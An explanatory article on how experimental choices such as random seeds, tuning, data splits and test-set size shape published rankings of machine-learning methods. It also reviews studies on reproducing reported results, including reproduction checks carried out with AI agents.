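# How experimental protocols shape published rankings of machine-learning methods

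## What a published ranking of methods claims

Machine learning is a way of building computer programs from examples instead of hand-written rules. To build a program that sorts news articles by topic, a researcher collects articles that people have already labelled and runs a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the program until its labels mostly agree with the human ones. That procedure, together with the routine the researcher uses to choose its settings, is a *method*. One run of the method produces a *trained model*. To argue for a new method, researchers usually run it and some older methods on the same data, score the resulting models, and print the scores in a table with the new method on top.

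In these experiments, the researcher typically divides the labelled examples into three parts. The method fits the model to the *training data*. The researcher uses the *validation data*, which language researchers call *development data*, to choose *hyperparameters*, which are settings fixed before training starts, such as the learning rate (how far each correction moves the model's numbers). *Tuning* means training with several values and keeping those that score best on the validation data. The researcher keeps the *test data* out of both steps, because a model that has memorised its training examples will score well on them but may fail on new ones. A *metric* turns the model's answers into a score; for news articles it could be accuracy, the percentage of correct labels. Most methods also use random numbers, for instance to set the model's starting values and to shuffle the examples.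 A *seed* is the number that determines these draws, and changing it usually produces a different model from the same method and data.

A *benchmark* is a dataset with an agreed split, an agreed metric and a public list of scores. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the practice to DARPA, the American defence research agency. DARPA had funded years of AI research that promised too much, and in the late 1980s it wanted a way to tell whether anything had improved. The *state of the art* is the best score so far on a benchmark, or the method that reached it. The existing methods in a comparison are its *baselines*. The *protocol* is all the choices made in scoring and comparing methods (datasets, splits, runs, tuning, metric, rule of comparison).

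Here is an invented example. A paper proposes a method called Cedar for classifying text and compares it with two baselines.

| Method | News: accuracy on 2,000 test articles | Reviews: accuracy on 1,000 test reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Alder (baseline) | 91.2% | 84.0% |
| Birch (baseline, previous state of the art) | 91.8% | 85.1% |
| Cedar (new) | 92.3% | 85.4% |

Suppose also that Cedar's inventors trained each method once per dataset, and that they tried forty hyperparameter settings for Cedar but ran Alder and Birch with the settings from their original papers. A reader could not learn any of this from the table alone.

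### Three claims in one table

The narrowest claim is that the trained Cedar model is better than the trained Birch model on this test set. On News, Cedar labels 1,846 of the 2,000 articles correctly and Birch labels 1,836; on Reviews, the lead is three reviews. The researcher can support this claim without varying anything, but it has little use because the test articles already have labels. A more useful claim is about future articles. A different 2,000 articles might shrink or reverse the ten-article lead, so the researcher has to allow for variation in the test examples. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together are enough to support this broader claim: the test data played no part in making the models, the test examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and there are enough of them.

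For some purposes, a claim about trained models is enough. *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) gives the example of a company that trains a classifier for blood cells and sells it as part of an instrument. A hospital that buys the instrument has no interest in how well another run of the same method would have done.

But Cedar's inventors are proposing a method, and they want to claim that Cedar beats Birch on data of this kind. Dietterich's example was an email program that learns to filter junk mail from whatever each user flags. The designer has to pick the learning algorithm without knowing any of the models it will produce. To support a claim about a method, a researcher has to vary the training data and the seed as well as the test examples, and repeat the tuning, since tuning is part of the method. One good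 trained model does not establish that the method is better. Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, found this mistake in a 2017 competition on sentence similarity, whose organisers called the winning team's model "the best overall system".

Readers often draw the even broader conclusion that Cedar is better at classifying text in general. Supporting that conclusion takes many datasets, and preferably several metrics. Dietterich called the question of which algorithm will do better on new domains "perhaps the most fundamental and difficult" one in the field. Yet in a sample of 103 papers from 2016 to 2021, Liao, Taori and colleagues, in *Are We Learning Yet?*, found an average of only 4.1 datasets per paper, and more than 65% of the papers used three or fewer.

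### A score as one draw from a distribution

A little notation makes the gap between the table and the claims easier to see. Hothorn, Leisch and colleagues (2005), in *The Design and Analysis of Benchmark Experiments*, treated the performance of a method as a random variable, because the data behind it are a random sample. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, extended that picture with separate terms for training and tuning. In simplified form, the score of method $A$ is

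$$s_A = s(A;\, S,\, \xi_O,\, \xi_H).$$

$S$ is the data sample, including its division into parts. $\xi_O$ is the randomness of training, such as the starting values and the order of the examples. $\xi_H$ is the randomness of tuning, such as which settings a random search tried. It also covers searches over a fixed grid, because somebody chose the grid's spacing more or less arbitrarily.

Two steps produce the model that is scored. Tuning takes the training and validation data $S^{tv}$ and returns hyperparameters, $\hat\lambda = \mathrm{HOpt}(S^{tv})$. Training then takes the same data and these hyperparameters and returns a model, $\hat h = \mathrm{Opt}(S^{tv}, \hat\lambda)$. Each step has its own source of randomness, and the test data add another when the researcher scores $\hat h$.

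Write $\mu_A = \mathbb{E}[s_A]$ for the average score over all these draws. The invented table contains one draw for each method and dataset. The claim about methods on data of this kind is a claim about averages, $\mu_{\text{Cedar}} > \mu_{\text{Birch}}$. The two are related by

$$s_{\text{Cedar}} - s_{\text{Birch}} = (\mu_{\text{Cedar}} - \mu_{\text{Birch}}) + (e_{\text{Cedar}} - e_{\text{Birch}}),$$

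where $e$ is the amount by which a particular score missed its average. Suppose Birch is really the better method on News, with an average of 92.0% against 91.9% for Cedar, and that single scores scatter around those averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a point. If the two errors are independent, Cedar still comes out on top in about 44% of such experiments. A shared test set helps somewhat, because an unusually hard batch of articles lowers both scores and part of the error cancels.

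Averaging repeated runs reduces only the noise from sources of chance that vary between runs. If Cedar's inventors reran both methods with ten seeds and averaged the results, they would shrink the contribution of $\xi_O$ but not those of the split or the tuning, so the average would look more stable than it is.

Researchers can sensibly compare methods by measures other than average performance. The framework of Hothorn and colleagues also allows comparisons of medians, or of how much a method's performance varies. Reimers and Gurevych note that researchers often care about the best a method can do after tuning, and discard runs that went badly. Two methods can rank differently by average than by best run, so a ranking means little unless its makers say which measure they used.

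Expressing the general claim in this notation requires averaging $\mu_{\text{Cedar}} - \mu_{\text{Birch}}$ over a population that includes many kinds of data. Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, point out that nobody has defined this population. It is unclear which datasets count as text classification, and in what proportions. A researcher can compute a mean over the datasets at hand, but can't work out how far it should hold for others without a defined population. Adding datasets makes the claim more plausible but doesn't solve this problem.

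### Internal and external validity

A ranking can mislead by lacking *internal validity* or *external validity*, two terms from the theory of measurement. Internal validity concerns whether the comparison on a single benchmark was fair and the measurement sound. External validity concerns whether the result carries over to other problems. Liao and colleagues used both terms in their 2021 meta-review, which drew on 107 survey papers from computer vision, language processing, recommendation, reinforcement learning and other areas. They distinguish a *learning problem*, which consists of one dataset and one metric, from a *task*, such as image classification, which is described in words and can be represented by many learning problems. In these terms, internal validity concerns the result on one learning problem, and external validity concerns whether that result holds for the task.

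Internal failures in a ranking include faulty test sets, overfitting from repeated use of the same test set, and poor baselines. Differences between implementations are the least obvious kind. BLEU, a standard metric for machine translation, depends on details that papers often leave out, such as how the software breaks text into words. Changing these details together can move a score by as much as 1.8 points, while the top two systems on one translation leaderboard were 0.14 points apart. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, the best of three implementations of one algorithm earned an average reward of nearly 2,000 on a simulated running task, compared with 500 for the worst. A researcher who used the worst one as a baseline would find it easy to beat.

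External failures can occur even when every number in the table is right. Liao and colleagues describe X-ray classifiers that seemed to detect collapsed lungs. Most of the positive training images showed a chest drain, a treatment for the condition, and the models had learned to detect the drain. When researchers removed those images, performance fell by more than 20% on the clinically relevant cases. For rankings, the relevant concept is what Liao and colleagues call *algorithm transfer*, which is whether a method that beats a baseline on one learning problem also does so on another. Residual networks, a design that made very deep image models trainable, are an example of successful transfer because they beat the older VGG design on both the large ImageNet benchmark and the much smaller CIFAR-10. But across models, higher ImageNet accuracy did not correspond to better results on a set of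 chest X-rays.

Freiesleben and Zezulka treat validity as a property of the inference someone draws from a table, so the same scores can support a modest conclusion without supporting a stronger one. Accuracy on ImageNet is a poor guide to accuracy on other photographs, but the order of models holds up much better. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls rankings the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks. If so, errors in the order matter more than errors in the scores.

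### From Dietterich to deep learning

Herrmann and colleagues trace warnings about these comparisons back to a 1988 editorial by Langley. Ten years later, Dietterich set out the statistical problem, listing four sources of variation that can make equally good algorithms look different: the choice of test data, the choice of training data, randomness inside the algorithm, and wrong labels in the test set. He then checked how often five statistical tests reported a difference where none existed, and advised researchers never to use two of them. His list omits tuning, which Hothorn and colleagues counted as part of fitting in 2005 and Bouthillier and colleagues later measured as a separate source of variation.

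Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, had a different complaint. Even a real difference, he argued, may be too small to survive contact with practice, where populations drift, class definitions change and the costs of different errors are uncertain. He took ten datasets at random from a large collection of published results and compared the best method on record with linear discriminant analysis, a technique from 1936. For each he asked how much of the possible improvement over always guessing the commonest class the old technique had already achieved. On an image segmentation dataset, guessing was wrong 76% of the time, the old technique 8.3% and the best method 1.4%, which gives

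$$\frac{76 - 8.3}{76 - 1.4} \approx 0.91.$$

The lowest figure among the ten was 85%.

Willi Sauerbrei pointed out to Hand that the same numbers can be read less gloomily, since the old technique made nearly six times as many errors as the best one. Hand replied that when both error rates are small, the difference affects few cases, and that real conditions wipe out small differences. The right measure depends on the application. Hand's measure, the difference in error rates, is more sensible for a lender whose customers change from year to year. He allowed in his *Rejoinder* that the ratio of errors might suit reading handwritten zip codes, where the data hardly change.

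Hand's suspicions about who runs the comparisons do not depend on that choice. Inventors test their own methods and know best how to get good results from them. He also quoted Hoadley's "ping-pong theorem", that either of two rival teams could beat the other's best model once it had seen that model's score. Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, objected that a method can be oversold and still be an advance. Hand agreed that there had been substantial advances and disputed only their size in practice. He guessed that the next large step would come from more computing power. In 2012 the neural network AlexNet beat its rivals on ImageNet by about 11 percentage points, a lead far too large for a lucky random seed to explain.

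Most later gains were much smaller, and deep learning made them harder to check. Deep learning methods have many hyperparameters, and one training run can take so much computation that researchers settle for a fixed data split and a few runs. Reimers and Gurevych compared a neural network method with itself, changing only the random numbers, and still found a significant difference on a standard test in roughly a tenth to a third of single-run comparisons, depending on the dataset. In the same year, Melis and colleagues reported that a standard recurrent network, when properly regularised, outperformed newer language models.

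## Reproducing a number and reproducing a conclusion

Suppose a second team doubts that Cedar beats Birch on the News data. The team could *rerun* the experiment with the inventors' code and data to see whether it gets 92.3% and 91.8% again. It could *reimplement* both methods, writing its own code from the descriptions in the paper. Or it could change something that shouldn't matter, such as the seed or the sample of articles, and see whether Cedar still wins. This last test checks the conclusion, and the team would not expect the same numbers.

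In *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible*, Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent (2019) draw the same distinctions, which they call methods, results and inferential reproducibility. They count a reimplementation as successful if it gives statistically similar values, so judging one requires knowing how much the original scores vary. A conclusion can also stop holding because models have since improved, even if the original experiment had no flaw.

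Researchers use "reproducible" and "replicable" in contradictory ways. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (Belz, Shimorina and colleagues, 2021) collected definitions by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), Rougier and colleagues, Whitaker and others, and found them incompatible. The ACM had swapped its two definitions when a standards body asked it to follow the usage of other sciences. *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility* (Raff and Farris, 2022) used "replication" for getting the same results from the original code. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) followed the ACM and called that "reproducibility".

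| Who | "Reproduce" | "Replicate" |
|---|---|---|
| ACM, since 2020 | Another team gets the result, partly with the authors' materials | Another team gets the result without them |
| Rougier and colleagues, 2017 | Run the same software on the same input | Write new software from the description |
| Whitaker, 2017 | Same code, same data | Same code, different data |
| Raff and Farris | An independent team gets the same qualitative result | The authors' code gives the same result |

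The confusion extends to what counts as reproducibility research. Raff and colleagues sorted 101 papers presented as work on repeatability, reproducibility or replicability into eight categories. The largest category, with about a fifth of the papers, was how to decide which of several models is better.

### A score that always comes back

Suppose Cedar's inventors set the random seed in their code to 7. Anyone who runs the code gets exactly 92.3% for Cedar and 91.8% for Birch, but Birch scores higher with every other seed. Rerunning the code reproduces the scores but can't reveal that the ranking is wrong, because every run uses the same seed.

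Real rankings can be nearly this fragile. Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent trained several designs of image classifier ten times each, with different seeds. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the order of eight designs changed so much between trials that a second trial would probably have given a different ranking from the first. The order was much steadier on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset of small photographs. A researcher who has run only one seed can't tell whether the ranking is stable. The usual advice for making results reproducible is to fix the seed and forget about it, but this can limit the conclusion to that seed. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, found it "surprisingly easy" to get a seed that performs much better or worse than average. Publishing many seeds with all their scores lets others both rerun each result and see the spread.

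Fixing the random seed doesn't always reproduce the number. *Improving the Reproducibility of Deep Learning Software* (2025) describes a case where retraining a network with the same pipeline, seed and graphics processor produced a differently structured model. According to *Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness* (2026), the same seed can give the random number generators of two software libraries different starting states.

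### How often language researchers get the same score

Belz and colleagues looked for every paper in natural language processing (NLP) that set out to repeat an earlier one. In 34 pairs of papers, the second team had tried to keep conditions as close as possible to the original. These gave 549 pairs of scores. In 36 of them the repeat produced no score at all, for instance because the code didn't work. Of the remaining 513 repeats, 77 matched the original exactly, 178 were better and 258 were worse. (The review gives the share of exact matches as 14.03%, which is 77 out of 549. Out of 513 it is 15.0%.)

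Exact agreement is a strict standard for methods that use random numbers, so the sizes of the differences matter more. About three fifths of the differences exceeded 1% of the original score, and about a quarter exceeded 5%. For Cedar, 1% is 0.9 points, nearly twice its lead over Birch on News.

Of the repeated scores that differed from the originals, 59% were worse, whereas chance alone should make repeats better about as often as worse. Belz and colleagues call the reason unclear. One possible explanation is that researchers publish the best of several runs, so a repeat will tend to come out lower. Another is that people make mistakes when they rebuild a system, and mistakes usually lower a score. The review can't separate these explanations, partly because it pools reruns with reimplementations. In one study it covers, a master's student had up to eight hours to reproduce each paper, and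 only papers with available code and data were included. Of 120 attempts to reproduce a score, 60 gave an identical score, 34 gave a different one and 26 failed.

None of this shows how often rankings changed, because two methods can both lose a point and stay in the same order. In one project that Belz and colleagues describe, researchers rebuilt six systems from a 2018 competition on understanding arguments. One score was identical, the other five were within 0.036 of the originals, and the ranking was the same. But the original test contained accidental clues to the answers, and when the researchers ran the systems on a corrected version, the scores fell sharply. This gave them reason to doubt that the systems understood arguments, even though they had reproduced the original results. Similarly, a published ranking of part-of-speech taggers held on the standard test split but not reliably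 on random splits.

### A competition rebuilt from its descriptions

*Challenge Results Are Not Reproducible* (Reinke, Grab and Maier-Hein, 2023) examines a ranking from medical imaging, where researchers often compare methods through *challenges*, or competitions on a shared dataset. In a 2019 challenge, seven teams competed to outline surgical instruments in images from operations. The organisers scored the teams by how well their predicted outlines overlapped with the true ones, and required each team to describe its method in enough detail for others to reproduce it.

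Reinke and colleagues reimplemented all seven entries from these descriptions. Where a detail was missing, they looked in the literature that the team cited, then in other literature, and finally copied whatever popular public implementations did. If two readings seemed equally likely, they trained both and kept the one that did better on validation data. The accuracy ranking came out like this:

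| Team | Original rank | Rank after reimplementation |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 2 |
| A2 | 2 | 1 |
| A3 | 3 | 5 |
| A4 | 4 (tied) | 3 |
| A5 | 4 (tied) | 4 |
| A6 | 6 | 7 |
| A7 | 7 | 6 |

*Kendall's tau* measures how well two rankings agree. To compute it, take every pair of teams and check whether both rankings put the same team ahead. Let $C$ be the number of pairs in the same order and $D$ the number in opposite orders. Without ties,

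$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2},$$

where $n$ is the number of teams. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. Seven teams make 21 pairs. Here 16 kept their order, four flipped (A1 with A2, A3 with A4, A3 with A5, and A6 with A7), and one pair was tied in the original. The usual correction for ties replaces the denominator with the geometric mean of the numbers of untied pairs in the two rankings, so

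$$\tau = \frac{16 - 4}{\sqrt{20 \times 21}} \approx 0.59.$$

The challenge also ranked the teams by robustness, meaning their fifth-percentile score, and for that ranking tau was only 0.40. A model that completely misses the instruments in just over 5% of cases gets a robustness score of zero. Four of the seven reimplementations scored zero, compared with two of the original entries. A team could guard against this by choosing a model that tends to mark too much rather than too little, but many teams did not properly explain how they had chosen their final model.

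Yet the original accuracy ranking had looked extremely stable. Reinke and colleagues tested it by *bootstrapping*. They made 1,000 new test sets of the same size as the original by drawing cases from it at random, with repetition, and ranked the entries again on each one. The average tau with the original ranking was 1.00. The two results are compatible because the bootstrap changes the test cases but keeps the same seven trained models, while the reimplementation changes the models. The bootstrap supports the claim that A1's trained model was better than A2's on images of this kind, but it doesn't test whether A1's method, as the team described it, would produce the better model again.

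The paper's title is broader than its evidence, which comes from one challenge with seven entries. Even there, the top two teams in the accuracy ranking stayed on top and the bottom two stayed at the bottom. Reinke and colleagues mainly blame poor documentation. For one team, they couldn't even identify the basic network design. But they also acknowledge that two identical training runs can give quite different results. Rerunning the original training code with new seeds would have shown how much of the reshuffling came from chance.

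### Whether releasing code solves the problem

Reinke and colleagues think the most effective remedy would be for all teams to publish their source code. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence for this in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*. They chose 30 highly cited studies from 2012, 2014 and 2016, dropped eight that needed data or hardware they couldn't get, and spent up to 40 hours trying to reproduce each of the rest. They reproduced at least part of six of the seven studies with public code and data, but only five of the fifteen with public data alone. Incomplete or poorly documented code was still enough, but poorly documented data often made the attempt fail.

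These samples are small. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 97% for the studies with code and from 15% to 58% for those without. Researchers who publish their code may also be more careful. The success rate without code also depends a lot on effort and expertise. Raff spent years reimplementing 255 papers in areas he knew well, and reported in 2019 that he had succeeded with 63.5% of them.

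Raff and Farris think the focus on code is misguided. They argue that if a paper comes without code, others can build on its method only by reimplementing it, so methods that don't work drop out and authors have to explain themselves properly. Published code removes that pressure, because authors can leave awkward details to the code and reviewers can check that it runs without checking that it matches the paper. Their main example is word2vec, a very widely used method from 2013 for representing words as lists of numbers. Researchers studied it using its released code, and it took six years for anyone to document publicly that the code and the paper describe different procedures. Raff and Farris object only to conferences forcing authors to publish code, and they admit that they don't know how to design a good experiment to test their argument.

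The word2vec case is also an argument for releasing code, since nobody could have found the mismatch between paper and code without it. In the surgical challenge, reimplementers who had only descriptions guessed the missing details. *RECLAIM* (2026) had four AI agents attempt to reproduce results from machine-learning papers. They succeeded in 13 of the 132 attempts where no code was available and they had to reimplement the method, and in 60 of the other 268. Stronger agents were available, so the difference between the two rates is more informative than the rates themselves.

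Much of the disagreement is about policy. Gundersen and colleagues also hold that a successful rerun is not enough, because the code may contain errors or fail to implement the method in the paper. But they want conferences to expect code and data by default, and perhaps to reject papers whose authors give poor reasons for withholding them. Code makes it easier to try a method on new data. They mention this only briefly, but for rankings it is the best argument for their policy. A sceptic with the code can also change the seed or the tuning, and so test the conclusion with much less work.

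### Checklists and reproducibility programmes

Conferences have mostly relied on checklists. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, introduced one in 2019, and NLP conferences followed in 2020. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 responses from four of these NLP conferences. Authors had to say whether their paper included each of up to 19 items, but were free to answer no. Of all the answers, 62.7% were yes. Most authors said they described their model, metrics and data splits, but only 45.9% said they linked to code. Of the submissions that had collected new data, 28.9% offered no way to download it. Omissions also tended to occur together, and a fifth of the submissions without code gave no running time, model size or description of the computers used.

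The true figures are probably worse, because authors reported on themselves. At NeurIPS 2019, 38.8% of submissions claimed to provide code, but at least one reviewer confirmed this for 27.7%. The items were also a weak test of the experiments. Authors had to say whether their paper stated how many hyperparameter settings they had tried and, in some versions of the list, how many training runs they had done. An author who had trained every method once, and said so, could truthfully answer yes.

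The checklists may not have changed reporting much. Magnusson and colleagues found higher reporting rates for eight of ten items than in a sample of 50 papers from 2018, but the newer rates were self-reported, while researchers had checked the older papers by hand, which is stricter. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used language models to read 56,800 papers from five AI conferences. The share of empirical papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. But the rise began before the checklists, and only 15 of 35 trends in reporting became steeper after a conference introduced a checklist, about as many as would be expected by chance. These results don't rule out an effect, because some practices were already so common that they had little room to grow, and one conference had only two years of data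 after its checklist was introduced.

Coakley and colleagues also estimate that 64% of the papers from 2024 are reproducible, up from 28% in 2014. They did not test any papers to get these figures. They applied the success rates of Gundersen and colleagues to the share of papers with code and data and to the share with data only, which for 2024 gives

$$0.64 \times 0.86 + 0.27 \times 0.33 \approx 0.64.$$

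An estimate for thousands of papers therefore rests on 22 attempts, all on studies from 2016 or earlier.

NeurIPS (2026) still requires its checklist and encourages, but does not require, authors to submit code. The bigger change is that researchers can now publish attempts at reproduction through the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which Joelle Pineau started in 2018 as a small community experiment and which is now an official NeurIPS track. Raff and Farris had called for such tracks in 2022, when they knew of only one conference that had one. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* rejects the idea that a paper is simply reproducible or not, and welcomes failed reproductions and tests in new settings as well as confirmations. Papers must first pass review at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

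AI agents have made it possible to check far more papers. In Dong, Zhang and Zheng's *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026), authors declared what their code should reproduce and an agent checked it. The audit covered 133 tables and figures across 36 papers and raised 20 issues after human review. The AI company Hugging Face invited volunteers with coding agents to test papers from ICML 2026, another leading conference. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that they examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%. Some of these failures may come from experiments that were too small, since Hugging Face offered each participant only $20 in computing credit, according to its *Reproducing ICML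 2026* (2026). Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so one attempt is often not enough to settle whether a claim holds.

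## Variation between training runs

Careful attempts to reproduce a ranking can disagree because the same method gives a different model each time someone runs it. Even if nobody changes the method, all of the following can differ from run to run:

| Source of variation | What differs between two runs |
|---|---|
| Initial weights | The random numbers the network starts from |
| Data order | The sequence in which training goes through the examples |
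| Dropout | Which parts of the network are switched off at each step, a common guard against memorising |
| Augmentation | Random changes to the training examples, such as cropping or mirroring a photograph |
| Numerical noise | Rounding errors, which can differ even when every seed is the same |
| Data sample | Which examples are in the training, validation and test data |
| Tuning | Which hyperparameters the search returns |

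Bouthillier and colleagues measured these sources separately on five tasks: classifying small photographs, outlining objects in images, judging the sentiment of film reviews, deciding whether one passage follows from another, and predicting how strongly protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. For each source of randomness in training, they ran the method 200 times, changing only that source's seed. To vary the data sample, they bootstrapped new training and test sets, keeping the two separate. They estimated numerical noise from 200 runs with every seed fixed. For tuning, they ran each of three popular search methods 20 times independently, trying up to 200 settings per search.

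Resampling the data produced the most variance between runs. Changing the initial weights generally produced less than half as much, about the same as changing the order of the examples. Tuning added about as much variance as the initial weights on average, even with 200 settings per search. Yet researchers who repeat their runs usually tune once and then vary only the initial weights.

The data sample matters so much mainly because test sets are small. If a model is right with probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent test examples, its measured accuracy has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. This formula closely matched the variation that Bouthillier and colleagues observed on their three classification tasks. For Cedar, which has an accuracy of about 92% on 2,000 news articles, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points, slightly more than Cedar's lead over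 Birch.

These measurements don't include variation from the original training of BERT, a language model that its makers trained on a large body of text. Both text tasks started from the same copy of BERT, and only the final layer got new random weights.

The variation caused by each source of randomness can't simply be added up to get the total. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a small language model five times under each of three conditions and recorded its loss, a measure of prediction error. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both varied. If the two effects were independent, varying both would have given about 0.0105. Five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, but the result is consistent with earlier findings that one small disturbance is enough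 to cause most of the variation.

A lucky seed can raise a model's test score without making the model better. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) compared repeated runs on separate parts of the test data and found that accuracy on one part was unrelated to accuracy on another. For fully trained models, the estimated error rate on unlimited new data had a standard deviation of only 0.033 percentage points between runs, and its variance was a twentieth of the variance on the test set. These models were almost equally good and differed mainly in which test examples they happened to get right. Published tables rank methods by test-set scores, so this luck can still determine the order.

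### Why averaging over seeds may not help much

Suppose Cedar's inventors tune once, keep the standard split, and average $k$ runs with different seeds. The luck of the split and the tuning affects all $k$ scores alike, so the scores are correlated. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single score when everything can vary, including the split and the tuning, and let $r$ be the correlation between two runs that share them. The variance of the sum of the scores is the sum of $k$ variances, each $\sigma^2$, and $k(k-1)$ covariances, each $r\sigma^2$. Dividing by $k^2$ gives the variance of the average:

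$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar s) = \frac{k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\,r\sigma^2}{k^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,r\sigma^2.$$

More runs shrink the first term towards zero, but the second grows towards $r\sigma^2$. Take $\sigma = 1$ point and $k = 20$. The *standard error*, which is the typical distance between the estimated average and the true one, is the square root of this variance. With independent runs ($r = 0$) it is $\sqrt{0.05} \approx 0.22$ points. With $r = 0.3$ it is

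$$\sqrt{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.3} \approx 0.58 \text{ points},$$

and no number of extra runs can bring it below $\sqrt{0.3} \approx 0.55$. Twenty of these correlated runs are worth about three independent ones.

The inventors could easily miss this because their runs differ only in the seed. They would typically see a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{1 - 0.3} \approx 0.84$ points between runs, divide it by $\sqrt{20}$, and report a standard error of 0.19 points, a third of the true value. Testing Birch on the same split cancels part of the error from the split but not from tuning, because they tune each method separately.

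Bouthillier and colleagues averaged up to 100 runs on each task and compared the precision of the result with that of an ideal experiment, which repeats everything, including the tuning, for every run. When only the initial weights varied, the average was no more precise than that of about two ideal runs on any task. Varying the data and everything else except the tuning took no more training runs and did much better, though the precision ranged from the equivalent of two ideal runs on one task to 100 on another.

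The same formula applies when a researcher splits one dataset repeatedly, because the splits reuse examples. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) traces the formula to Nadeau and Bengio (2003). A common approximation sets $r$ equal to the share of the data held out for testing. By this approximation, using more than five splits would add little when a fifth of the data is held out. In experiments on tissue images and text, Eve and colleagues found that the gains continued for longer than the approximation implies. Twenty splits could reduce the noise from the test examples as much as making the test set about 11 times larger.

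### Two language systems in the wrong order

In 2016, two teams published systems for finding the names of people, places and organisations in text. Both reported F1 scores, which combine the share of a system's answers that are right with the share of the real names it finds. Ma and Hovy reported a higher score than Lample and colleagues and concluded that their own system was significantly better. Reimers and Gurevych (2017), in *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference*, ran both teams' code many times, changing only the random seed.

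| System | Published F1 | Reruns | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Hovy | 91.21 | 86 | 89.99 | 90.64 | 91.00 |
| Lample and colleagues | 90.94 | 41 | 90.19 | 90.81 | 91.14 |

The reruns reversed the order of the two systems, and the difference between their scores was statistically significant. Ma and Hovy's published score was higher than all 86 scores from reruns of their system. But the two systems' median scores differed by only 0.17 points. If the scores follow bell curves centred on these medians, Ma and Hovy's system would still score higher in about 28% of comparisons based on one run each.

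Researchers often train several models and report the test score of the one that did best on the development data. But for the system by Lample and colleagues, the run with the best development score reached only 90.31 on the test data, while the second-best reached 91.00. In 2018, Reimers and Gurevych tested this practice on seven language tasks by comparing a method with itself, using the development score to pick the best of 50 runs for each side. A standard significance test still found a difference in 9% to 29% of comparisons, depending on the task, when it should have found one in at most 5%. On one task they also tried larger numbers of runs, and the rate stopped falling after about 40 or 50.

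Repeating a comparison under many conditions can still produce a clear answer. In the 2017 paper, Reimers and Gurevych compared two designs for a network's last layer on the same name-finding data, using 232 random combinations of the other settings. One design performed better in 90.5% of them. On another task, detecting mentions of events, the same design performed better only 38.1% of the time.

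### Reinforcement learning with a handful of runs

Variation between runs tends to be larger in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network's early actions affect the data it learns from later. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running task, with the same settings but different seeds. They divided the runs into two groups of five and compared the averages with a standard test, which gave $p = 0.0016$. A difference this large should be very rare if the groups were alike. This single demonstration doesn't show how often such a split would occur, but some papers at the time averaged fewer than five runs or picked out the best few.

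*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) examined this variation on a much larger scale, mainly using Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games that allows an algorithm two to three hours of play per game. Most published results on the benchmark came from three or five runs. Agarwal and colleagues ran five algorithms 100 times each, then repeatedly drew small groups of those runs to see what a team with fewer runs might have found. The published order of two of the algorithms, DER and OTR, was probably wrong.

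Papers on this benchmark usually reported the median score across games. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that a reliable median requires 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that many researchers thought were enough. With few runs, the median was also biased, and the amount of bias varied between algorithms. One algorithm's expected median differed between five runs and 100 runs by more than a third of its average lead over a rival. Agarwal and colleagues recommended averaging the middle half of the scores instead, which needs fewer runs.

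They also re-analysed published comparisons on other benchmarks. On six simulated control tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones their inventors had claimed to beat. For Procgen, a set of 16 games, they estimated how often a run of the newer algorithm would beat a run of the older one on a randomly chosen game. For several published improvements, the estimate was only 50% to 70%, and for one it was 40% to 50%. An estimate of 60% can still reflect a real improvement, because an algorithm that is better on average can lose many individual comparisons when runs vary a lot.

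On the full Atari benchmark, the confidence intervals for an algorithm called C51 and an updated version of the older DQN overlapped substantially, although researchers considered C51 much better. The overlap doesn't show that the two perform equally well. As Agarwal and colleagues point out, comparing them requires an interval for the difference. Their evidence is stronger against how confidently researchers had ranked these algorithms than against any particular ranking.

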